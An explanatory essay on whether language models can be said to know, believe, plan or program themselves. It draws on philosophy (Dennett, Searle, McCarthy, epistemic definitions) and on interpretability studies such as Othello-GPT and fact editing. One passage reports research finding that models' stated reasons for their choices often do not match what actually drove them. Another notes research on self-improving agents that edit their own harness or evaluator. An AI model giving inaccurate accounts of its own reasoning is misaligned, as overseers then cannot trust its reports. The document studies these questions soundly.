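# Whether AI systems know things, make plans or program themselves

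## How a language model produces an answer, and three ways of reading words like "know"

A language model is a neural network that, given a piece of text, assigns a probability to everything that could come next. It is the core component of AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some people who use, build or write about these systems say that they know facts, plan what they will write and, more recently, program themselves. Others say that the systems only output the most likely words. Both descriptions are partly claims about how the systems work, so researchers can compare them with what happens inside and around a model. They also depend on what a word like "know" means when applied to a machine. Philosophers and computer scientists were already debating that question in the 1970s, using chess computers and thermostats as examples.

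### From a prompt to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software cuts the text into tokens, and the network converts each token into a list of numbers. The network then multiplies and adds these numbers in a series of layers, using weights, which are numbers set by training. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the transformer, the dominant design, is distinctive because at each layer a token's list of numbers takes in information from other tokens, in proportion to their relevance. This lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". At the end, the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

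Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, uses the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities in the second column below, with practically nothing left for the rest of the vocabulary. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

| Next token | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
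| an | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Buzz | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The network outputs only this list. Ordinary software then chooses a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In a hundred runs, about sixty continue with "Neil", thirty with "an" and ten with "Buzz". The software adds the chosen token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until it chooses a token that marks the end. After "Neil", the token "Armstrong" is almost certain. After "an", the text may continue with "American astronaut named Neil Armstrong". After "Buzz", it will most likely continue with "Aldrin", and the system will then have output a falsehood even though "Neil" was six times as probable as "Buzz".

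Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours the most likely token, while a temperature of 2 narrows the differences between them. As T approaches zero, the chance of drawing "Neil" approaches 1.

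Nothing described so far holds a conversation. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a simple chatbot as a model inside two loops. The inner loop samples tokens until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's text and the system's. In the simple system Shanahan imagined in 2022, the developers also place a hidden passage before the user's question. The passage introduces a conversation with a clever and knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample questions and answers, which makes an answer the likely continuation.

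Engineers call the software around a model its harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists standing instructions, tools, memory, control code and stopping rules among the harness's parts. A model in a harness is an agent if it repeatedly observes, acts and checks the results in pursuit of a goal, but not if someone runs it only once. People use "language model" loosely for the model and harness together, which causes confusion because "it looked up the answer" can be true of the whole system but false of the network inside it.

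### Where "it outputs the most likely response" is right and wrong

The phrase fits pretraining fairly well. In this first stage of training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. It repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. One can say of a base model, as Shanahan does, that a prompt about the Moon really amounts to a question about which words tend to follow those words in human writing. But "likely" has to mean likely by the model's estimate, because many of the prompts people type have never appeared before, so there is no count to look up.

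The phrase is inaccurate about sampling, because the software may draw a token other than the most likely one. Even careful writers simplify this step. Millière and Buckner, for example, write that a model generates text by appending the most probable next tokens, which is accurate only when the temperature is close to zero. Always taking the most likely token also may not produce the most likely response. Suppose "Well" has a probability of 0.5 as an opening and leads to ten equally probable continuations, while "Yes" has a probability of 0.3 and is nearly always followed by a full stop. Each response that opens with "Well" then has a probability of 0.05, while "Yes" on its own has a probability of nearly 0.3. Software that always takes the most likely token will never output "Yes", because it will always open with "Well".

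Reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities represent. After pretraining, developers usually train the model on example conversations and then on scores. The scores come from people ranking its responses, or from a program checking whether its code passes tests. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more probable. Shanahan illustrates this with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or a crude insult, with equal probability. If the developers have told their raters to favour neutrality, the trained model will output something like "a well-known politician".

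Shanahan thinks that this further training changes little. In his view, the result is still a model of human language, slightly skewed, as if the developers had expanded the original collection with texts that raters prefer. That is reasonable for light adjustments. It is harder to maintain for a model that developers have trained at length against test suites, because "likely" then means likely in a body of text that nobody wrote. Millière and Buckner say that the later stages of training optimise a model for functions beyond next-token prediction, which describes such models better.

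The word "only" brings in a different mistake, which Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This is the argument that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. A training objective determines what counts as success, but not how the network achieves it. For example, the correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", not "is". A network could choose the verb by matching the nearest noun, which works for many sentences but fails for this one, or by keeping track of the subject. Ahuja and colleagues, whose work Millière and Buckner cite, trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other, and the models still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

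In principle, a giant table of stored conversations could also produce answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981, and philosophers have called it Blockhead. Language models memorise some passages, but they are not literally Blockheads, because their capacity for memorising is limited and they produce text that their training data does not contain. A network can also change its method during training. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to trace the values of variables through short programs, and found that it moved from shallow shortcuts to a general procedure that works whatever the variables are. To find out which mechanism a model uses, researchers have to examine the trained model.

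### Mental words as predictions of behaviour

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave an early defence of using mental words for machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct, and sometimes necessary to express what people know about its state. He called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

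Partly as a provocation, McCarthy applied this to a thermostat. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, such as beliefs about who won the battle of Waterloo or about its own beliefs. When the upstairs of his own house grew too hot, it was because a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", as a valve was stuck. Neither of the two thermostats suspected of having a mistaken belief had one.

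McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its complete code. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden even when its code is available, and simulating it could be a billion times too slow. It is also often easier to find a fault by asking what false belief the program has, then looking for where that belief is in the code.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had reached a similar position in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which distinguishes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent could try to trace the electrical currents through the machine (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance), but the best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either. The opponent could still ask which move would be most rational, given the machine's goals and information, and expect that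 one (the intentional stance). Dennett thought it misplaced to wonder whether the computer really has beliefs, since a player who speaks of its "information store" instead makes the same calculation and the same prediction.

The best argument for the predictive reading is that it works in practice. Nobody can predict a chatbot's reply by doing arithmetic on billions of weights, but a user who reasons "it knows I am a vegetarian, so it won't suggest beef" will usually be right.

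The main objection is that too many things would count as having beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle replied to McCarthy's thermostat example that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He added that if most machines have beliefs, the theory can no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver.

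McCarthy preferred ascribing no more beliefs than are needed to account for the behaviour, which leaves stones with none. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a stricter condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways, after many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. Saying "it wants food" therefore unites facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because one switch explains everything it does.

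Dennett resisted the idea that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. In *The intentional stance*, he imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. He argued that if they never saw people as believers, they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour. But his reply is about patterns in behaviour, and Blockhead could show the same patterns as a person.

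### Mental words as claims about internal states

Someone who says that a model knows something may mean that the network contains a state that carries that information and helps cause the answer. Millière and Buckner describe a test for each part of this claim. To test for the information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a feature in the model's internal activity. In the example of the keys, the feature would be whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the information is present. The model might still not use it, so researchers also make an intervention, in which they change or erase that part of the activity and see whether the output changes to match. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number in a model, it became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

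The same tests have worked for something closer to a fact about a situation, the position on a game board. Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from Othello games, and probes could read the board position from its activity. When researchers altered that activity to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Later studies found that the model seems to rely on many local, sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure.

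The internal-state reading can distinguish between systems that behave alike. It can also explain mistakes. Suppose a model puts a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe shows "plural" at that moment, and correcting the activity corrects the verb. That is good reason to say the model wrongly represented the subject as plural. McCarthy's view partly fits this reading too, even though he ascribed beliefs to thermostats. He disliked defining belief by behaviour alone, because one mental quality can keep another from showing. For example, a person may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

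It is hard to establish which state a probe has found and whether that state counts as a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that supposedly detected whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training, so they had probably picked up something that merely accompanies truth. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have robust internal representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, because a model's answers change with the wording of the question.

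A more basic dispute is whether training on text can produce states whose function is to track the world. Butlin argued that next-token prediction seems to be the wrong objective for producing such states. Mollo and Millière reply that later training on human preferences selects internal states partly for their contribution to factually accurate answers. If they are right, the difference between a base model and a chatbot affects how the word "know" applies, as well as the word "likely".

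### Mental words as figures of speech

People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle thought people naturally apply words for their own minds to tools because tools serve human purposes. He held that neither the door nor a programmed computer literally understands anything.

In his Chinese room argument, Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which others. The rules are so good that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

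Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only a part, and that the whole system, with its rulebook and scratch paper, does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand a word. McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), called the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll, after Stevenson's characters. Everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that this does not show that Jekyll doesn't, provided that the process meets the other conditions for understanding. The two sides disagree about whether the man is the right place to look for understanding, and Searle's story does not settle that. Searle also meant his conclusion to hold for any program, so no probe or intervention could count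 against it.

Shanahan argues for a more moderate version on different grounds. He compares Bob, who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, with a simple question-answering system that gives the same answer. Bob can consult a map, ask someone else or argue the point, and he can change his mind as a result. This simple system can do none of these things. Shanahan also considers the bare model inside it, and distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words from knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, he suggests, knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little. He accepts that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does, but nobody means it literally when they say that Wikipedia "knew" something.

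In his 2024 note, Shanahan wrote that his subject is when a word is appropriate, and he rejected readers' interpretation that he was claiming chatbots are just next-token predictors and cannot have beliefs. He wrote that the original setting for the word "belief" is a creature that can find things out for itself, for instance by walking over to a pot to see whether it has water in it. A text-only chatbot cannot look into the pot. A system that takes in images, fetches web pages, runs code or steers a robot comes closer to such a creature, and the word needs less caution at each step. For dialogue, Shanahan and two colleagues had earlier suggested treating the system as playing a role, so that one can describe what the character says and wants without ascribing a mind to the machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes up this suggestion.

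The figurative reading keeps people from assuming that a model has other human traits, such as an interest in the person asking. Its weakness is that the line between literal and figurative use is disputed. Cappelen and Dever, whose view Millière and Buckner summarise, start from the fact that people mean it literally when they say a chatbot answered their question. They argue that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that a chatbot answers has a reason to accept that it has beliefs and intentions too. And by Shanahan's own standard, the verdict on the chatbots of 2022 does not carry over to an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and revises its answer, because that agent is finding something out, if only about the program.

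### McDermott's warning about names

Engineers can mislead themselves with mental words. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised his colleagues in AI research for labelling pieces of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", because this assumes what they ought to show. He called these labels wishful mnemonics. He suggested naming the main loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carries out some part of understanding.

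Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same habit in later decades. An IBM executive said that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, described when it "thought" it would win. Mitchell accepted that the speakers may intend such words as shorthand, but she worried that the public takes them literally and that they also shape how experts think about their own systems.

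Many recent models write out a long passage of intermediate steps, called "reasoning", before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes the reasoning tokens, the sequence that the model generates and then takes as input, from the reasoning text, which is the same sequence as a person reads it in English. The tokens carry the state of a computation from one run of the network to the next. The evidence is against assuming that the English describes that computation accurately. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

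McDermott's exercise also applies to labels that play down what a program does. Someone who renames the loop "MERELY-PREDICT" has shown no more about it than the colleague who named it "UNDERSTAND".

### What "programs itself" could mean

McDermott would have wanted to replace the label "programs itself", and this can be done by asking what changed. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers use the terms self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve for very different things. They define self-improvement as a process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, and an evaluator determines what counts as better. The evaluator may be a test suite, a proof checker, a trained judge or a person.

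Often a model changes only its output. It drafts a program, runs it, reads the error and writes a corrected version. The model is programming something other than itself, because its weights and harness stay the same. The gain disappears with the session unless someone saves the result. Such revision depends heavily on outside feedback. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without it, and that naive attempts can make answers worse.

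An agent can also change its harness without changing the model that the harness calls. For example, it might add the line "run the tests before submitting" to its standing instructions, or rewrite the code that governs its tools. Every later run starts from the edited version, so these changes can build up indefinitely. Because a harness is text and ordinary code, people can read what the agent altered, and Chen and colleagues regard such changes as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself.

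Changing the weights alters the model itself. A model may contribute to the change by writing training examples or grading its own answers, but a training algorithm calculates the new weights. These changes normally happen in a separate training phase and persist in every later use. In test-time training, however, software updates the weights while the model is in use, typically for a single query or session.

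In each of these cases, a person may approve every change, only audit the results, or take no part. People who speak of recursive self-improvement mean AI that designs and builds its own successor, which then does the same, and some reserve the term for a process without humans. But in nearly all the work Chen and colleagues surveyed, the system improves against a fixed evaluator and people check the results. They found very little research on systems that also rewrite the evaluator, and therefore change what counts as "better", with no person reviewing the changes.

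## Does GPT-4 know that the Earth is round?

When asked what shape the Earth is, GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, answers that it is round. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked whether that is enough to say that GPT-4 knows it. Computer scientists who measure what language models know have often assumed that a correct answer is enough. In a common test, a researcher turns a fact from a database into a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and counts the model as knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. But the same model may fill that gap with "Berlin" and complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg".

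Fierro and colleagues therefore took five definitions from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and worked out what each would require of a language model.

### Five definitions and one sentence

According to the best-known definition, a person knows something if it is true, and the person believes it and is justified in believing it. Mary knows that there are five oranges on the table because there are five and she counted them. For a model, Fierro and colleagues treat belief as high confidence in "round" compared with alternatives such as "flat". They use this comparison rather than the probability of the whole sentence because a model can give a fairly high probability to almost anything grammatical. As justification, they accept either a passage in the training data that states the fact and that researchers can link to the answer, or a sound chain of reasoning.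 GPT-4 might write, for instance, that the Earth's shadow on the Moon is always curved.

That test is fairly easy to pass, perhaps too easy. Fierro and colleagues say someone has to verify the reasoning steps, but the steps can be correct without being the reason the model gave its answer.

The philosopher Edmund Gettier also raised a problem in 1963, which is that a justified belief can be true only by luck. In a well-known example, John looks at a field, mistakes a dog for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from his view. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that he knows there is a sheep there. Similarly, a model that output "round" whenever someone asked about the shape of anything large would be right about the Earth by luck, however well it could recite the argument about the Moon.

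Linda Zagzebski's definition is meant to exclude such luck. It requires a belief to come from intellectual virtue, meaning that the believer aims at the truth and reaches it because of that aim. To meet this definition, GPT-4's answer would have to come from something that favours truth, not from how often "Earth" and "round" appear together. The internet contains flat-Earth forums as well as astronomy textbooks, so researchers could try to trace the answer to particular texts and use a probe to see whether the model distinguishes reliable texts from unreliable ones. Fierro and colleagues say that how to test for this is an open question.

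Crispin Sartwell thinks that true belief is enough for knowledge, but he is strict about belief, which has to form part of a coherent system. In the version for language models, a model believes a statement *p* in this strict sense only if it meets three conditions:

- it is confident of *p*;
- it is confident of every statement that follows from *p*;
- it is not confident of any statement that implies that *p* is false.

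GPT-4 would have to agree that the Earth is not flat, however the user words the question. It would also have to accept what follows from roundness, for example that a traveller who keeps going straight ahead will eventually return to the starting point, and reject the claim that a ship can sail off the edge.

Fierro and colleagues tried this on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed and also answered that platypuses have fur. But it answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Those two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model did not know that they are by the strict definition.

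This seems too harsh. Many people who know what a platypus is would say that mammals don't lay eggs, because it is nearly always true. Someone who says that the Earth is a sphere, that a sphere has the same radius everywhere and that the Earth bulges at the equator has made the same kind of slip. The second condition is even more demanding. Infinitely many statements follow from any one, so if we took the condition literally, nobody would know that the Earth is round.

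J. L. Austin's more practical definition avoids this. It counts a belief as knowledge if the belief leads, with high probability, to correct predictions about its relevant consequences. Llama-3 meets this standard because its rule about mammals and eggs works most of the time. Researchers already use a similar standard when they edit facts in models. If they change the club that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for, they check whether the model also changes his league and the country where he lives. For GPT-4 and the Earth, the relevant consequences might include time zones, flight routes and eclipses.

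Timothy Williamson holds that knowledge is basic and that belief should be explained as an attempt at knowing. On Fierro and colleagues' version of this view, a model knows a statement only if the statement is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank is whatever the model outputs, GPT-4 would also know that the Earth is flat once a user persuaded it to write that. The bank could instead be a separate component that holds only knowledge, but nobody had found one in a language model when Fierro and colleagues wrote.

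### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people to rate their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. About half were philosophers and 36% were computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means a score of 4 or 5 and "disagree" a score of 1 or 2.

| Definition of knowledge | What GPT-4 would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
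| Justified true belief | Confidence, with a source or sound reasoning | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | An answer that results from aiming at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Coherent true belief | Confidence in all that follows and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Belief that predicts well | Mostly correct answers about relevant consequences | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |
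| Presence in a knowledge bank | The statement stored or simply output | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |

Nobody yet knows how to test for knowledge under the definition that philosophers favour most. Most tests of language models rely loosely on true belief or on useful prediction, which philosophers tend to reject. The wording of the survey may explain some of that rejection. It did not mention that beliefs have to be coherent, and it used the word "useful" for Austin's definition, which may have suggested that all knowledge must serve some purpose.

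The groups also disagreed about the models. Among philosophers, 54% said that language models don't know things now and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists. When asked about such models in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said that they could know things. Few respondents objected in principle to non-humans knowing things (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists), but that question also covered animals.

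The sample included only about 38 computer scientists, so each one shifts a percentage by more than two points, and the small differences mean little. The large difference over present models probably arises partly because the groups accept different definitions. They may also disagree about the facts. Most of the computer scientists reported a better understanding of language models than the philosophers did, and the philosophers reported a better understanding of epistemology.

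### When an internal state counts as a belief

Every definition in the table except the knowledge bank requires belief, and in the platypus example the model's answers were the evidence for belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think researchers should look inside the model instead.

Payments can encourage people to report their confidence honestly. Suppose you announce a confidence *x* that a claim is true, and you receive 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. You can expect to earn the most by announcing your real confidence. Someone who is 90% sure expects 91 cents from saying so and only 90 cents from claiming to be certain. This does not work on a language model, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, and they have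 no comparable access to a brain.

Researchers would look for an internal tag that marks statements as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to output. Pretraining does not reward truth as such, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution did not either. It favoured people who left more descendants, and people track the truth about some things as a by-product.

They set four conditions for calling such a tag belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. First, the tag should be accurate, marking "The Earth is round" as true and "The Earth is flat" as false, and doing similarly well on other matters that the training data covers. Second, it should be coherent, so that "The Earth is not round" gets the opposite mark to "The Earth is round". Third, it should be uniform, so that the same tag works across subjects. If a pattern separates true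 from false statements about planets but fails for statements about history, it may be tracking something about planets rather than truth. Finally, the model has to use the tag, so that switching it from true to false changes the output.

A probe can do well on one condition and fail another. The probes in the previous section that failed on negated sentences were accurate on the kinds of statement used in training, but not coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that no language model may have a state that meets the conditions. In that case, they think it would not be very useful to talk about a language model's beliefs.

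### Do models have "superficial beliefs"?

Newer evidence on these conditions is mixed. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) cite their 2025 finding that the confidence models report does not obey the basic rules of probability. That counts against coherence, at least in what models report. In the new study they looked at choices, starting from what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls superficialism, the view that having a belief depends on stable patterns in behaviour and not on what is inside.

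Freedman and Toni tested four models, including GPT-5-mini, each with and without extended reasoning. They gave the models a choice between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

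They then fitted a formula to each model's choices. The formula multiplies the difference between the two options on each attribute by a weight, then adds up the results to predict the choice. Suppose a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1 for safety. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they tie on everything else. Efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of A and safety contributes 2 in favour of B, so the total is −0.5. A standard conversion (1/(1 + *e*^0.5)) turns this into a 38% chance of choosing A, so the formula predicts B, mainly because of safety.

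On new problems, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices. But the model named the attribute that, according to the formula, contributed most to its choice in only 61.0% of cases. Some of the mismatches were near-ties, and the disagreement fell to 11% where one attribute clearly dominated. The models also did not name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

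Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the formula and the model's own account differed on which attribute drove the model's choice. Removing the attribute the formula had picked out changed the choice 59% of the time, and removing the one the model had named changed it 36% of the time. So the formula was the better guide to what affected the choice.

This is evidence that something like a stable priority guides the choices, which is relevant to the condition of use, although the researchers did not look for that state inside the model. The choices were only partly coherent. When the researchers reordered the attributes, swapped the labels or sampled again, two choices on the same problem agreed 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The study provides little evidence about accuracy, because the problems were designed to have no single right answer, or about uniformity, because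 each theme had its own weights. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak, local form of belief that falls short of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

The result matters more for justified true belief. If models' explanations of their own simple choices are often wrong, then a good explanation of why the Earth is round is weak evidence that the model reached its answer that way.

### Othello-GPT: reading the board from inside

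Use is easier to test in a game, where researchers know exactly what the model's "world" contains. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't show which colour is on which square, but a player needs to know this to tell which moves are legal.

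Othello-GPT, described in the previous section, was given only lists of moves, yet probes could read the board from its activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a thought experiment to explain why this is striking. You hear a bird outside calling out moves in your Othello game, nearly all of them legal. You look out and see that it has arranged two kinds of seed in a grid that matches your board. It would be hard to keep believing that the bird was only repeating familiar sequences of sounds.

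The original experiment, in Li and colleagues' *Emergent World Representations* (2022), used a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The probes worked well only if they were small neural networks. Linear probes, which just take a weighted sum of the model's activity, did poorly. One reasonable objection was that the neural-network probes, being more powerful, might be computing the board state themselves from traces of the moves.

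In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the simple probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Because the players alternate, a pattern that means "black" at one move means "white" at the next. When the researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead, they could read the board from weighted sums of the model's activity. They could also control the model's moves by adding to and subtracting from that activity. This largely answers the objection, because a weighted sum can do little of the computation needed to work out the board, and because the intervention changed what the model did.

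*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the exercise with seven types of model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and compared their internal representations using methods developed for matching words across languages. The paper describes the result as more direct evidence that models trained on moves learn the board.

The main remaining doubt is whether models like this have a coherent picture of their world. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a world model as something compressed that can be run like a simulation, captures causes and yields predictions. A collection of rules of thumb can give correct answers without being a world model. Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* describes two tests that MIT researchers used to tell the difference. The model should treat the same next steps as possible after any two routes to the same place, and it should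 be able to distinguish routes that lead to different places. One of their models gave nearly flawless driving directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the city map that its directions implied, they found impossible structures. The model also did badly when something unexpected changed.

So Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it. Researchers can also measure how coherent a model's picture of its world is, but how coherent it must be to count as a "world model" is a matter of definition. People who find their way around a city well may also have a distorted map of it in their heads. None of this shows that GPT-4 represents the Earth as a ball, because Othello-GPT was a small model trained on a single game, and it tracked a changing position rather than a lasting fact.

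### Tacit knowledge of a fact

Experiments on language models and the location of the Eiffel Tower are more similar to the case of the Earth. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses them to argue that these models can have tacit knowledge, a concept from the philosopher Martin Davies.

A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when it contains no readable rule but a single internal mechanism is responsible for all the cases that the rule covers. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An older kind of AI program might store the line "Paris is the capital of France" and look it up, which is explicit knowledge. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches the rule, which is a very weak condition because the same behaviour can match many rules. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may conform both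 to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and we may not be able to tell from its answers which, if either, it uses.

Davies set three conditions: the inputs and outputs must stand for something, all the inputs that concern the same fact must go through a common mechanism, and those inputs must share some property that sends them there. Davies thought that neural networks fail the last condition, because they represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding changes the definition by relaxing this condition. She argues that it is enough for a network to represent similar inputs in similar ways, since this also directs them to the same mechanism.

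In 2022, Meng and colleagues ran experiments to investigate whether there is a common mechanism. They disrupted a model's activity until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Then they restored the activity piece by piece and found that the pieces that brought "Paris" back were mostly in the middle layers. Next they edited the weights there so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model's completions of paraphrases usually changed too, whereas only the edited sentence should have changed if the model had memorised separate sentences. Its completions about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. After a similar edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

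The same test for the Earth would be to edit a model so that it answers that the Earth is flat. If the model had tacit knowledge of the Earth's shape, its answers about horizons and sailing round the world should also change, while its answer about the shape of Mars should stay the same.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues later found that editing other places in the network worked about as well as editing the place the restoring test had picked out. A successful edit therefore does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made, or in any single place. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. People follow grammatical rules they could not state, and some philosophers would not call this knowledge.

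In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul avoid that question by granting language models "instrumental knowledge", which consists of having certain abilities. They then ask how far this includes the "worldly knowledge" that people have, which they connect with structured models of the world. GPT-4 has instrumental knowledge of the Earth's shape if it can answer questions about it, explain it to a child and correct an essay that gets it wrong. It has more worldly knowledge the more these abilities draw on something like an internal globe. This distinction makes it possible to say precisely what is missing. But calling the abilities "knowledge" is a decision about how to use the word, and someone who accepts Zagzebski's definition has no reason to agree to it.

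### The argument that the answer means nothing

All these accounts assume that GPT-4's answer is a statement about the Earth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that an output has a literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, GPT-4's output "The Earth is round" is neither true nor false, so it cannot express knowledge.

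Their case for needing intentions begins with ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. The sentence about the Earth is ambiguous too. "Round" can mean shaped like a ball or like a disc, so someone who believes in a flat, circular Earth could sincerely say that the Earth is round.

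They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which language it is in. It is enough if Sita has a concept of the animal and this concept explains why she says "bat", even without a conscious intention.

The case against models having such intentions rests partly on factual claims. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that tokens often do not match units of meaning, that training concerns only which tokens follow which, and that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever meaning is relevant. The last claim is true only when the token enters the network. After a few layers, the activity for "bat" will differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Researchers could use probes and interventions to test whether that difference affects what the model writes next. Hattiangadi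 and Schoubye could answer that the activity still needs an interpretation, but then their argument would no longer depend on how models encode words.

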